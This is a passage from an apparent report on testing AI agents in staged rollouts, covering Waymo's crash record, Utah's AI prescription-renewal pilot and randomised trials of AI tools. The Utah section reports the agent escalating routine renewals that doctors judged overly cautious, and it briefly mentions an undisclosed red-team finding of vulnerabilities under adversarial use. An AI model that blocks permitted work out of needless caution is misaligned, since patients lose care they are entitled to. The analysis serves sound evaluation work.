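An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large benefit. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, on a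 small sample. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage. The institute's president said the current system for collecting crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on ordinary city streets. They are much weaker evidence about freeways, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a statistical test. It began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them, partly to improve how its cars handle construction zones, although it said the cars were getting through such zones more than 10,000 times a day (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).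 That total is reassuring about freeway construction zones only if many of the zones were on freeways.

In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*). It began restoring freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (sequence from Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid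 "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo said the freeway closures led to no collisions or injuries. If so, these incidents would not have appeared in its crash statistics even if the comparison had included freeways. Its good record on city streets is therefore compatible with its freeway problem. Giving an agent a new permission is like allowing a car onto freeways, so the team should start a new count of clean uses each time.

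Pooling different versions of the software causes a similar problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, so it is difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, that pooling is normal in vehicle-safety research, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average benefit so far, but it can't show whether the latest update is safe.

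Waymo's experience also shows the risk of restarting too soon after a fix. Waymo made changes after the May incidents, but its cars entered closed freeway lanes again, and by late November it was still working on a remedy. Regulators are also investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

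The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long to test a fix. If a fault used to appear once every 10 days, it would take about 30 days without the fault, at the same level of use, to show with 95% confidence that the fix had reduced the rate at all. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 300 such days.

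## Running a pilot under human review: Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has published the contract, some early results and much of the official correspondence for its pilot of AI prescription renewals, so outsiders can follow how a supervised pilot works. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an agent that decides whether a patient can get more of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Utah normally reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for one company for a limited time, to learn whether they should change. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, runs for 12 months, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

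### From request to pharmacy

A patient creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside company, and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the agent can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

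The agent must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal, and they can send any case back to a Doctronic doctor.

The agent can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Its list of about 190 drugs still includes antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed that patients have recent laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinner apixaban or the diuretic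 chlorthalidone. Both drugs were on the list, so the exclusions were looser than the office described.

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of requests the agent accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. The report also includes excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The company must report complaints and any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". But the agreement does not require Doctronic to contact each patient after a renewal, so it may not learn about a patient who goes to hospital with a drug reaction and doesn't report it to the company.

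### Which rules apply

The signed agreement sets three phases, but later accounts describe two of them differently.

| Phase | Signed agreement | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | The first 250 renewals in each drug class |
| 2 | Doctors review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review a 10% sample |
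| 3 | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sampling |

The first discrepancy arose because the state changed the rule. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office gives no date for the change, but another law firm, Hooper Lundy, was already describing a limit for each drug class on 14 January in *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026).

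The new rule is safer in one respect, because many successful renewals of blood-pressure pills can no longer end advance review for blood thinners. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the published drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before advance review has ended for every group. But the state now counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic says many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so the 250 prescriptions in a group could come from far fewer than 250 people. Even 250 independent renewals without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 1.2% in that group.

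The signed agreement is the better guide to phase 2. The 10% figure appears in Dinsmore's summary and in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but not in the state's list of changes to the contract. In April, state officials also described phase 2 as requiring a clinician's review soon after each prescription goes out. If five of 1,000 renewals were unsafe, doctors who reviewed all 1,000 would see all five, but a 10% sample would have about a 59% chance of including none of them.

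The agreement lists measures for each phase but sets no number that any of them must reach. The phase 1 measures are the share of requests the agent approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often a prescription reaches the pharmacy without technical trouble. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed. The approval rate is not clearly a measure of success, since an agent could raise it by being careless. The office must approve the move to phase 2, but outsiders can't check that decision against a standard set in advance.

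### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and in 97% either the first or a second doctor agreed. The agent escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

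| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wants more information, second would renew | 43 |
| Renew | Both want more information | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thinks it overly cautious | 87 |

The 1,000 is only for illustration. Published accounts of the results give percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. We also can't work out the number from the fact that the pilot was still in phase 1, because under the new rule Doctronic could handle well over 1,000 prescriptions without any group reaching 250. If there were 200 requests, the true rate behind the 91% could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. With 2,000 requests, the range would be about 89% to 92%.

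The disagreements were fairly mild. According to TechTarget, the first doctors to disagree with a renewal wanted more information, such as lab results. That is different from finding that the drug would have hurt the patient.

Utah's data sheet, which Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and that seems right for a first phase. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The agent would then approve some of the 87 requests in every 1,000 that it escalated unnecessarily, and probably some of the 193 that it was right to escalate. The tuned agent would be a new version, so the first five months would be weaker evidence about how it performs. The agreement provides for continuous improvement but does not require the count of 250 to restart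 after a change.

### What doctors' agreement can measure

In phase 1, the doctors' review protects patients and produces the data the state will use to judge the agent. It probably works much better as protection than as evidence. A doctor who stops a bad renewal prevents the harm, but a phase without injuries shows only that the agent and the doctor are safe together. Phase 2 removes the doctor's check before the drug goes out.

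Agreement can look high simply because renewal is usually the right answer. The first reviewers agreed with the agent in about 85% of all cases, counting both renewals and escalations. They would have renewed about 74% of the prescriptions, so a program that approved every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agent clearly distinguished between cases, but its advantage over automatic approval is smaller than it appears from the 91% figure.

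The doctors also judged each renewal on information the agent had gathered. The office acknowledged in its May memo that a full medical record can contain kidney tests, a recent pregnancy or a hospital discharge summary that dispensing records lack. If a hospital stopped a patient's blood-pressure drug last week, but the prescription still looks active and the patient doesn't mention the change, the agent could recommend renewal and the doctor could agree. That mistake would raise the agreement rate.

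The office replied that many ordinary renewals are based on no better information. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they don't have, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve requests in a queue with little review. This is a fair argument against holding the agent to a higher standard than many ordinary renewals meet. But it doesn't make agreement a better measure of safety, because two reviewers who lack the same fact will tend to make the same mistake.

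Reviewers who see the agent's answer first may also lean towards it, a tendency called automation bias. Utah's reviewers did not approve everything, so they were doing some checking, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many objections they would have raised on their own. The company could find out by hiding the agent's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the reviews. If doctors wanted more information in 9% of cases when they saw "renew" and in 20% when they saw no recommendation, the agent's answer would be suppressing more than half of their objections. About 250 reviews in each half would be enough to detect that difference. Planting errors among the reviews would also help.

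The reviewers in the first five months were Doctronic's own physicians. There is no evidence that they were dishonest, but they knew what result their employer wanted, and many of these cases are judgement calls. Doctronic also supplied the analyses of the disagreements, which rated the risk from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are mildly reassuring about the disagreements, but they would not cover cases in which the agent and the doctor made the same mistake.

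The 97% figure also depends on a generous way of counting, in which agreement from either doctor was enough. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only if the first had not agreed with the agent, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The first doctor alone agreed 91% of the time. If second doctors had also reviewed those renewals, and had wanted more information in 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the agent only about 83% of the time.

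In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because nobody should expect an agent to agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another. But second opinions on only the disputed cases can't show how often doctors agree in general. A better test would have two outside doctors independently decide a random sample of cases, with fuller records and without seeing the agent's answer. Because doctors can all agree and still be wrong, somebody would also need to contact the patients a few weeks later.

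### Attackers and "typical users"

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside red-team report had "identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office said that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It also said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not describe the attacks or how often they succeeded.

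The red-team finding and the clean record can both be true, because a small pilot may attract no attackers and a doctor was checking every renewal. Phase 3 will have much less protection. If one request in 1,000 came from someone trying to trick the agent, 100,000 requests would include about 100 attempts, and a monthly review of 5–10% would cover only five to 10 of them.

The hard stops are a good safeguard if they are a fixed list that no conversation can change. They would protect against the most obvious abuse, getting a controlled drug, but not against someone getting a permitted drug that is dangerous for them. Ordinary patients may also give false information. A patient who fears losing an antidepressant may play down side effects, and the agent would then have to notice the same kind of false answer that a red-teamer might give.

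In phase 1, the office was right to give more weight to the pilot record than to the red-team report, since a successful attack still had to get past a doctor. Red-team results matter more in the decision to move to phase 2, where a successful attack can reach the pharmacy directly. The agreement's measures for that decision don't include an attack test. The state should require one for each drug group about to advance, using the version that will run without advance review.

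### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the program immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the agent was available to patients. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may need to change the dose or notice that the drug no longer works. Patients who skip this reassessment, they said, may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

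The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data and later set up a working group with the board.

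The state had a strong answer to the request for immediate suspension, because patients in phase 1 had a doctor's check that would have stayed in place while the two sides talked. Its answer to the board's longer-term worry was weaker. The required visits after a limited number of renewals should catch some outdated prescriptions, but the pilot mainly measures whether a doctor agrees with a renewal at the time, which can't show whether patients do worse over several years. Officials also cited "safety benchmarks", but the agreement sets no numbers for them.

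After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the drug list and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of certain blood thinners. It also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or accept a free video appointment, and that it delete a clause stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Flecainide and the headache drug butalbital are now off the list. Expert criticism of the list led to more specific safety changes than the agreement rates did, which is a good reason to show such a list to independent specialists before launch.

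On 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong patient safeguards and continued physician oversight. By then, the state had begun an independent review of the pilot, including outside checks of the data that Doctronic reports. The review's findings should carry more weight than the company's own figures, provided the reviewers examine the original cases and don't just check the arithmetic.

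### Benefits left for later

The office said in its three-month update that it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them after establishing safety. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock availability, support for several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Doctronic cites an estimate that 125,000 people die each year in the United States because they don't take their medicines, but that estimate doesn't measure how much the agent reduces the problem. The company also cites heavy repeat use, which is stronger evidence that patients like the service than that they take their medicines.

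Doctronic could have collected data on benefits from the first patient, such as the time from request to pharmacy, but the agreement lists that measure only in phase 3. It makes sense to decide on safety first, but how much risk is acceptable also depends on how much good the agent does. Without early figures, the state will have to approve phase 2 knowing little about the benefit, and it may find it harder to assemble a fair comparison group once more patients use the agent. The office also acknowledges that it does not know how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients.

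### The newer pilots and the position in December 2026

In October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, as fellow participants Doctronic and Legion Health do. Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor therapy, and Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health also signed contracts to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

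Nolla's pilot is riskier than renewing prescriptions because nobody has yet prescribed the drug for the patient, although the drugs themselves are mild. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 500, then review only samples. The article reported on 8 October that August AI and Expect Fitness had not yet begun.

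Utah has tightened several rules for pilots like Nolla's that start new treatment. Two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, according to the office's FAQ, though ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one. To advance, the agent needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full advance review. Outside evaluators will also review new proposals before approval.

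A published pass mark is a clear improvement, though 95% is not very demanding for Nolla, which already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. The state also needs to specify how it will count agreement, because Doctronic's results would fail a 95% mark if only the first doctor's view counted but pass if agreement from either doctor were enough. The ban on missed hard stops is probably the more useful rule, because it targets dangerous errors directly and agreement on other cases can't make up for a miss.

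The new agreements do not mean that Doctronic's agent has passed its own pilot. Fierce Healthcare reported that the agent was still in phase 1 seven months after the partnership began. The pilot's initial term ended in October 2026, and the office said that any continuation would require a decision. As of early December, it is not publicly clear whether the office extended the pilot, moved any drug group to phase 2 or received the independent reviewers' findings. If the agreement ended on schedule, Doctronic owed the state a final report, covering any harm to patients, by late November. The office's own annual report to the legislature was due by 30 November.

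## Testing whether the agent causes the benefit

To learn whether Doctronic's agent helps patients take their medicine, Utah would need to know what the same patients would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group of patients who don't use the agent. The estimate is less reliable the more the two groups differ.

### Why a pilot's own results mislead

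Pilot users are often keen volunteers, so comparing them with everyone else can exaggerate the agent's benefit. Suppose 90% of patients who use a renewal agent get their pills on time, compared with 80% of other patients. If 88% of the users would have got their pills on time anyway because they are better organised, the agent has added two percentage points, not 10.

The benefit can also shrink as the novelty wears off. If an email assistant saves each user 40 minutes a day in the first two weeks of a pilot, 20 in the next two and 10 in the last two, the average is 23 minutes, more than twice the saving at the end. Savings can instead grow as users learn what a tool is good for. A comparison group alone doesn't account for these changes, so the team should report results week by week and keep following its early users.

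Comparing the same people before and after they get the agent avoids the volunteer problem, but other conditions can change in the meantime. Suppose an office takes an average of 10 hours to answer a customer in June and seven in August, after it gets the agent. If offices without the agent also went from 10 hours to eight because August is quiet, the agent probably saved one hour instead of three.

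Users' own estimates of how much they have gained are also unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased their time by 19%.

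### What happened when METR repeated the trial

The estimated 19% slowdown was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers were also an unusual group. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, the projects had very high standards, and only 44% had previously used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings or that later models would not speed up work.

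METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 10 programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps.

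The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more programmers to refuse. Suppose AI would halve the time for four of a programmer's 10 tasks and make no difference to the other six. If the programmer submits only those six, even a perfectly run trial will find no benefit.

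The first trial also had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial. This selection seems to have worsened as the tools improved, so METR thinks the second trial probably understated the gains. A team that wants to compare work with and without its agent should therefore set up the comparison before people come to depend on the agent.

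Programmers' opinions remain a poor substitute for testing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Newer tools may well have made most of these workers faster, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

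### Comparing people by what they were offered

In the first METR trial, programmers could choose not to use AI on a task where it was allowed, but the researchers still counted that task in the AI group. This method, called intention-to-treat analysis, compares people or tasks by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards.

Suppose a health system offers a prescription-renewal agent to 1,000 patients chosen at random and withholds it from another 1,000. Of the patients offered the agent, 600 use it and 400 don't. 90% of the users and 70% of the non-users get their pills on time, compared with 80% of the patients who weren't offered it.

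Across all 1,000 patients with the offer, 82% got their pills on time, compared with 80% of the group without it, so the offer added two percentage points. If it made no difference to people who ignored it, the average benefit for the 60% who used the agent was about 3.3 points (2 ÷ 0.6). Users did 10 points better than the group without the offer, but they were probably the better-organised patients, while that group included both better-organised and less organised patients.

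The two-point figure is usually the right one for deciding whether to expand, because a health system can offer an agent but can't make people use it. But the figure depends on how many people accept the offer, which may change in a wider release.

Intention-to-treat analysis needs a result for every person or task assigned to a group. In METR's second trial, one programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. If the hardest tasks go unfinished like this, the remaining ones will make working without AI look faster than it is. The analysis also can't account for tasks that programmers never submitted to the trial.

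### Members of the public using chatbots

A randomised trial can also show that a capable model gives its users no benefit. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

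When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

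Much of the loss happened during the conversations. In 16 of the 30 exchanges the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their answers. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

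Tests with simulated patients would not have given adequate warning. When the researchers replaced the people with AI models acting as patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. A team can use simulated customers to find broken tools, as Nubank does, but should not use them to estimate how much real customers will benefit.

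The participants were not ill and the models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to today's chatbots. Newer models might ask better questions, although Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with real users. The design is still worth copying because it compares people who have the tool with people who don't. Park and colleagues recommend the same comparison for tools that support a person's decisions, instead of comparing the person with the AI.

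Technical faults sometimes stopped GPT-4o and Llama 3 from answering, and the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. That was reasonable for a study of the models' advice, but a team testing a finished product should keep such people in the results, because users get no help when an agent doesn't respond.

### Designs that fit a rollout

Four designs suit staged rollouts particularly well.

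| Design | How it works | When it suits a rollout | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation | Chance decides which people get the agent | One person's agent has little effect on anybody else | People without the agent may borrow it or feel its effects |
| Randomisation by site | Chance decides which clinics, offices or towns get the agent | Staff share patients, calendars or procedures | The team needs many sites |
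| Stepped-wedge trial | Every site gets the agent, in random order | The agent already looks safe, and the team can't launch everywhere at once | Trends over time and updates to the agent can distort the result |
| Randomised early access | The team holds a lottery among people who have asked for the agent | Demand exceeds the places available | The result covers only people who wanted the agent, and the comparison ends when everyone gets it |

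Individual randomisation usually needs the fewest people, but it can be badly misleading when users affect one another. Suppose half of an office gets a calendar assistant that is quick to claim the best meeting times. Its users save 10 minutes a day, and their colleagues lose 10 minutes fitting around them. A comparison of the two halves shows a 20-minute benefit, although the office as a whole saves no time. Comparing whole offices with and without the assistant would avoid the error.

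Randomising by site gives less information per person, because people at the same site tend to resemble each other. With only two clinics, one with the agent and one without, nobody could separate the agent's effect from the other differences between the clinics, even by adding more patients at each.

A stepped-wedge trial randomizes the order in which sites get the agent. Suppose a health system randomly divides its 12 clinics into groups A, B and C. Each month, one more group gets a renewal agent that raises the share of on-time renewals by three percentage points. Over the same period, a new pharmacy system raises that share at every clinic by two points a month.

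| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 85% (agent) | 87% (agent) | 89% (agent) |
| B | 80% | 82% | 87% (agent) | 89% (agent) |
| C | 80% | 82% | 84% | 89% (agent) |

Comparing clinics with and without the agent within month 2 or within month 3 gives the correct benefit of three points. The overall averages, 87.7% with the agent and 81.3% without it, differ by more than six points because most of the results with the agent come from later months, when every clinic was doing better. Month 4 adds little because every clinic had the agent by then.

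The order in which clinics start using the agent must be random. If the keenest clinics go first, as they often do, even a comparison within one month will partly reflect how keen the clinics are. The team should also avoid large updates to the agent halfway through, or it will be hard to tell whether later clinics did better because of the new version.

A stepped-wedge trial assumes that every site will eventually get the agent, which can conflict with making broad release depend on evidence. Park and colleagues consider the design attractive when people already expect the technology to help. For an agent that can do serious harm, the steps should begin only after it has passed its safety tests, and the protocol should let the team stop between steps. If the launch stops after month 3, the comparisons from months 2 and 3 are still usable.

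Randomised early access is probably the cheapest option for a consumer product. A company with a waiting list, as Anthropic had for its Chrome extension, can draw names by lottery and compare those who get in with those still waiting. The wait has to be long enough to see whether novelty has worn off. Anthropic admitted everyone left on its list only 13 days after expanding to 10,000 users, which would have been too short.

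Stage 5 of the example ladder for the email assistant already requires a comparison group. The team could randomly assign its 2,000 volunteers to send ordinary emails with or without approval, then use a lottery or a stepped-wedge launch for the growing groups in stage 6.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes as they type and warns them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who assessed visits in an early comparison of 39,849 visits judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool had improved care, and 75% called the effect "substantial".

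Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her spot signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is good evidence that the tool can help, but one case can't show how often it does.

A later randomised trial tracked patient outcomes. According to ReachMD, it took place in 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 52 clinicians to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. Randomising clinicians is a compromise between randomising patients and randomising clinics. It prevents each clinician from switching between working with and without the tool, though colleagues in the same clinic could still learn from each other.

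The results, published in June 2026, cover 9,691 patients. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool judged that those with it wrote more complete notes and made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity warnings safe and appropriate, and the researchers linked no serious adverse event to the tool.

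These results don't prove that the tool has no effect on patients. If the two groups were about the same size, the data fit anything from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. That range is too narrow, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Each clinician saw about 94 patients in the trial, so even a very slight similarity (ρ = 0.01 in the formula for repeated uses) would mean the 9,691 patients provide only as much information as about 5,000 independent patients.

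A real benefit could also be too small to detect, because most patients in primary care recover even after a clinician's mistake. Suppose such mistakes cause a quarter of treatment failures and the tool prevents 15% of those failures. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.9%, and a trial would need more than a million patients to have a good chance of detecting the change.

Better decisions are therefore reasonable evidence of benefit when the link between those decisions and patients' health is well established. But the team should describe the benefit as better decisions, and not convert it into an estimate of lives saved. ReachMD reports that the researchers want larger studies and tests outside Kenya.

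### Showing that an agent is not worse

Sometimes an agent is meant to lower costs or shorten waits while keeping people's results about as good. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new option's results are worse than the old one's by more than a margin the researchers set beforehand.

Suppose a health system would accept a fall of up to two percentage points in on-time renewals if an agent saved enough staff time. A small trial finds a fall of one point, with a 95% confidence interval from a three-point fall to a one-point rise. The agent fails the test because a fall of more than two points is still plausible, even though the difference is not statistically significant. A larger trial might narrow the interval to a fall of between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The agent would then pass, even though it almost certainly reduces on-time renewals slightly.

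A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women used this approach for breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, AI estimated each woman's risk, then one radiologist read most mammograms with its help and two read the riskiest. Interim results published in 2023 showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The researchers could not yet tell whether the system was missing dangerous cancers, because such cancers might not appear until months or years after a screening that found nothing.

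*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit.

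This is strong evidence that the AI system can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number of cancers found between screenings, since the 12% fall could be due to chance. The trial took place in one country with one AI system. A hospital that expanded its use of the system in 2023 because of the workload figures would have turned out to be right, but it would have taken a risk that the interim results could not measure.

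Intention-to-treat analysis can make a harmful agent look safe in a non-inferiority trial, because people who ignore the agent make the two groups more alike. Suppose following an agent's advice raises a clinician's error rate from 2% to 4%, but clinicians follow it in only one case in 10. The error rate for the whole group would be 2.2%, and the agent might pass the trial. Researchers therefore usually also analyse the people who used the agent as intended, and want both analyses to agree.

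### Whether trials can keep up

The strongest practical objection to all these designs is that developers may replace the agent before the results arrive. Fosset and colleagues note that a conventional trial often takes several years from design to publication, by which time the model may be out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. The participant in METR's first trial who described holding tasks back thought that citing its result even three months later would be a mistake.

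*Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (METR, 2026) describes a trial that its author, Luca Righetti, helped run. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to have either AI models or only the internet, then had them do basic molecular biology lab work for eight weeks. It tested whether AI could help an untrained person do dangerous work, but the causal question is the same for a benefit. AI did not significantly raise the share of people who completed the three core tasks, though it seemed to help with some steps. This surprised most experts, partly because one model had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

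The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is probably infeasible. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict what people can do.

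His proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that controls access to a model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a danger, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning fails for models whose weights have been published, and for agents that can do irreversible harm before the safeguards are tightened.

One way to keep a trial useful as models change is to test the things that change more slowly. A new model may arrive every few months, but the approval screen, the patients and the clinic's procedures usually stay the same for longer. Righetti's trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which later trials can use as a rough baseline. The size of the benefit can change much more between versions. METR estimated that AI increased the time 16 programmers took by 19% in its first trial, but reduced it by 18%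 for the 10 who returned for the second. A team should therefore not assume that an effect measured with an old version will hold for a new one.

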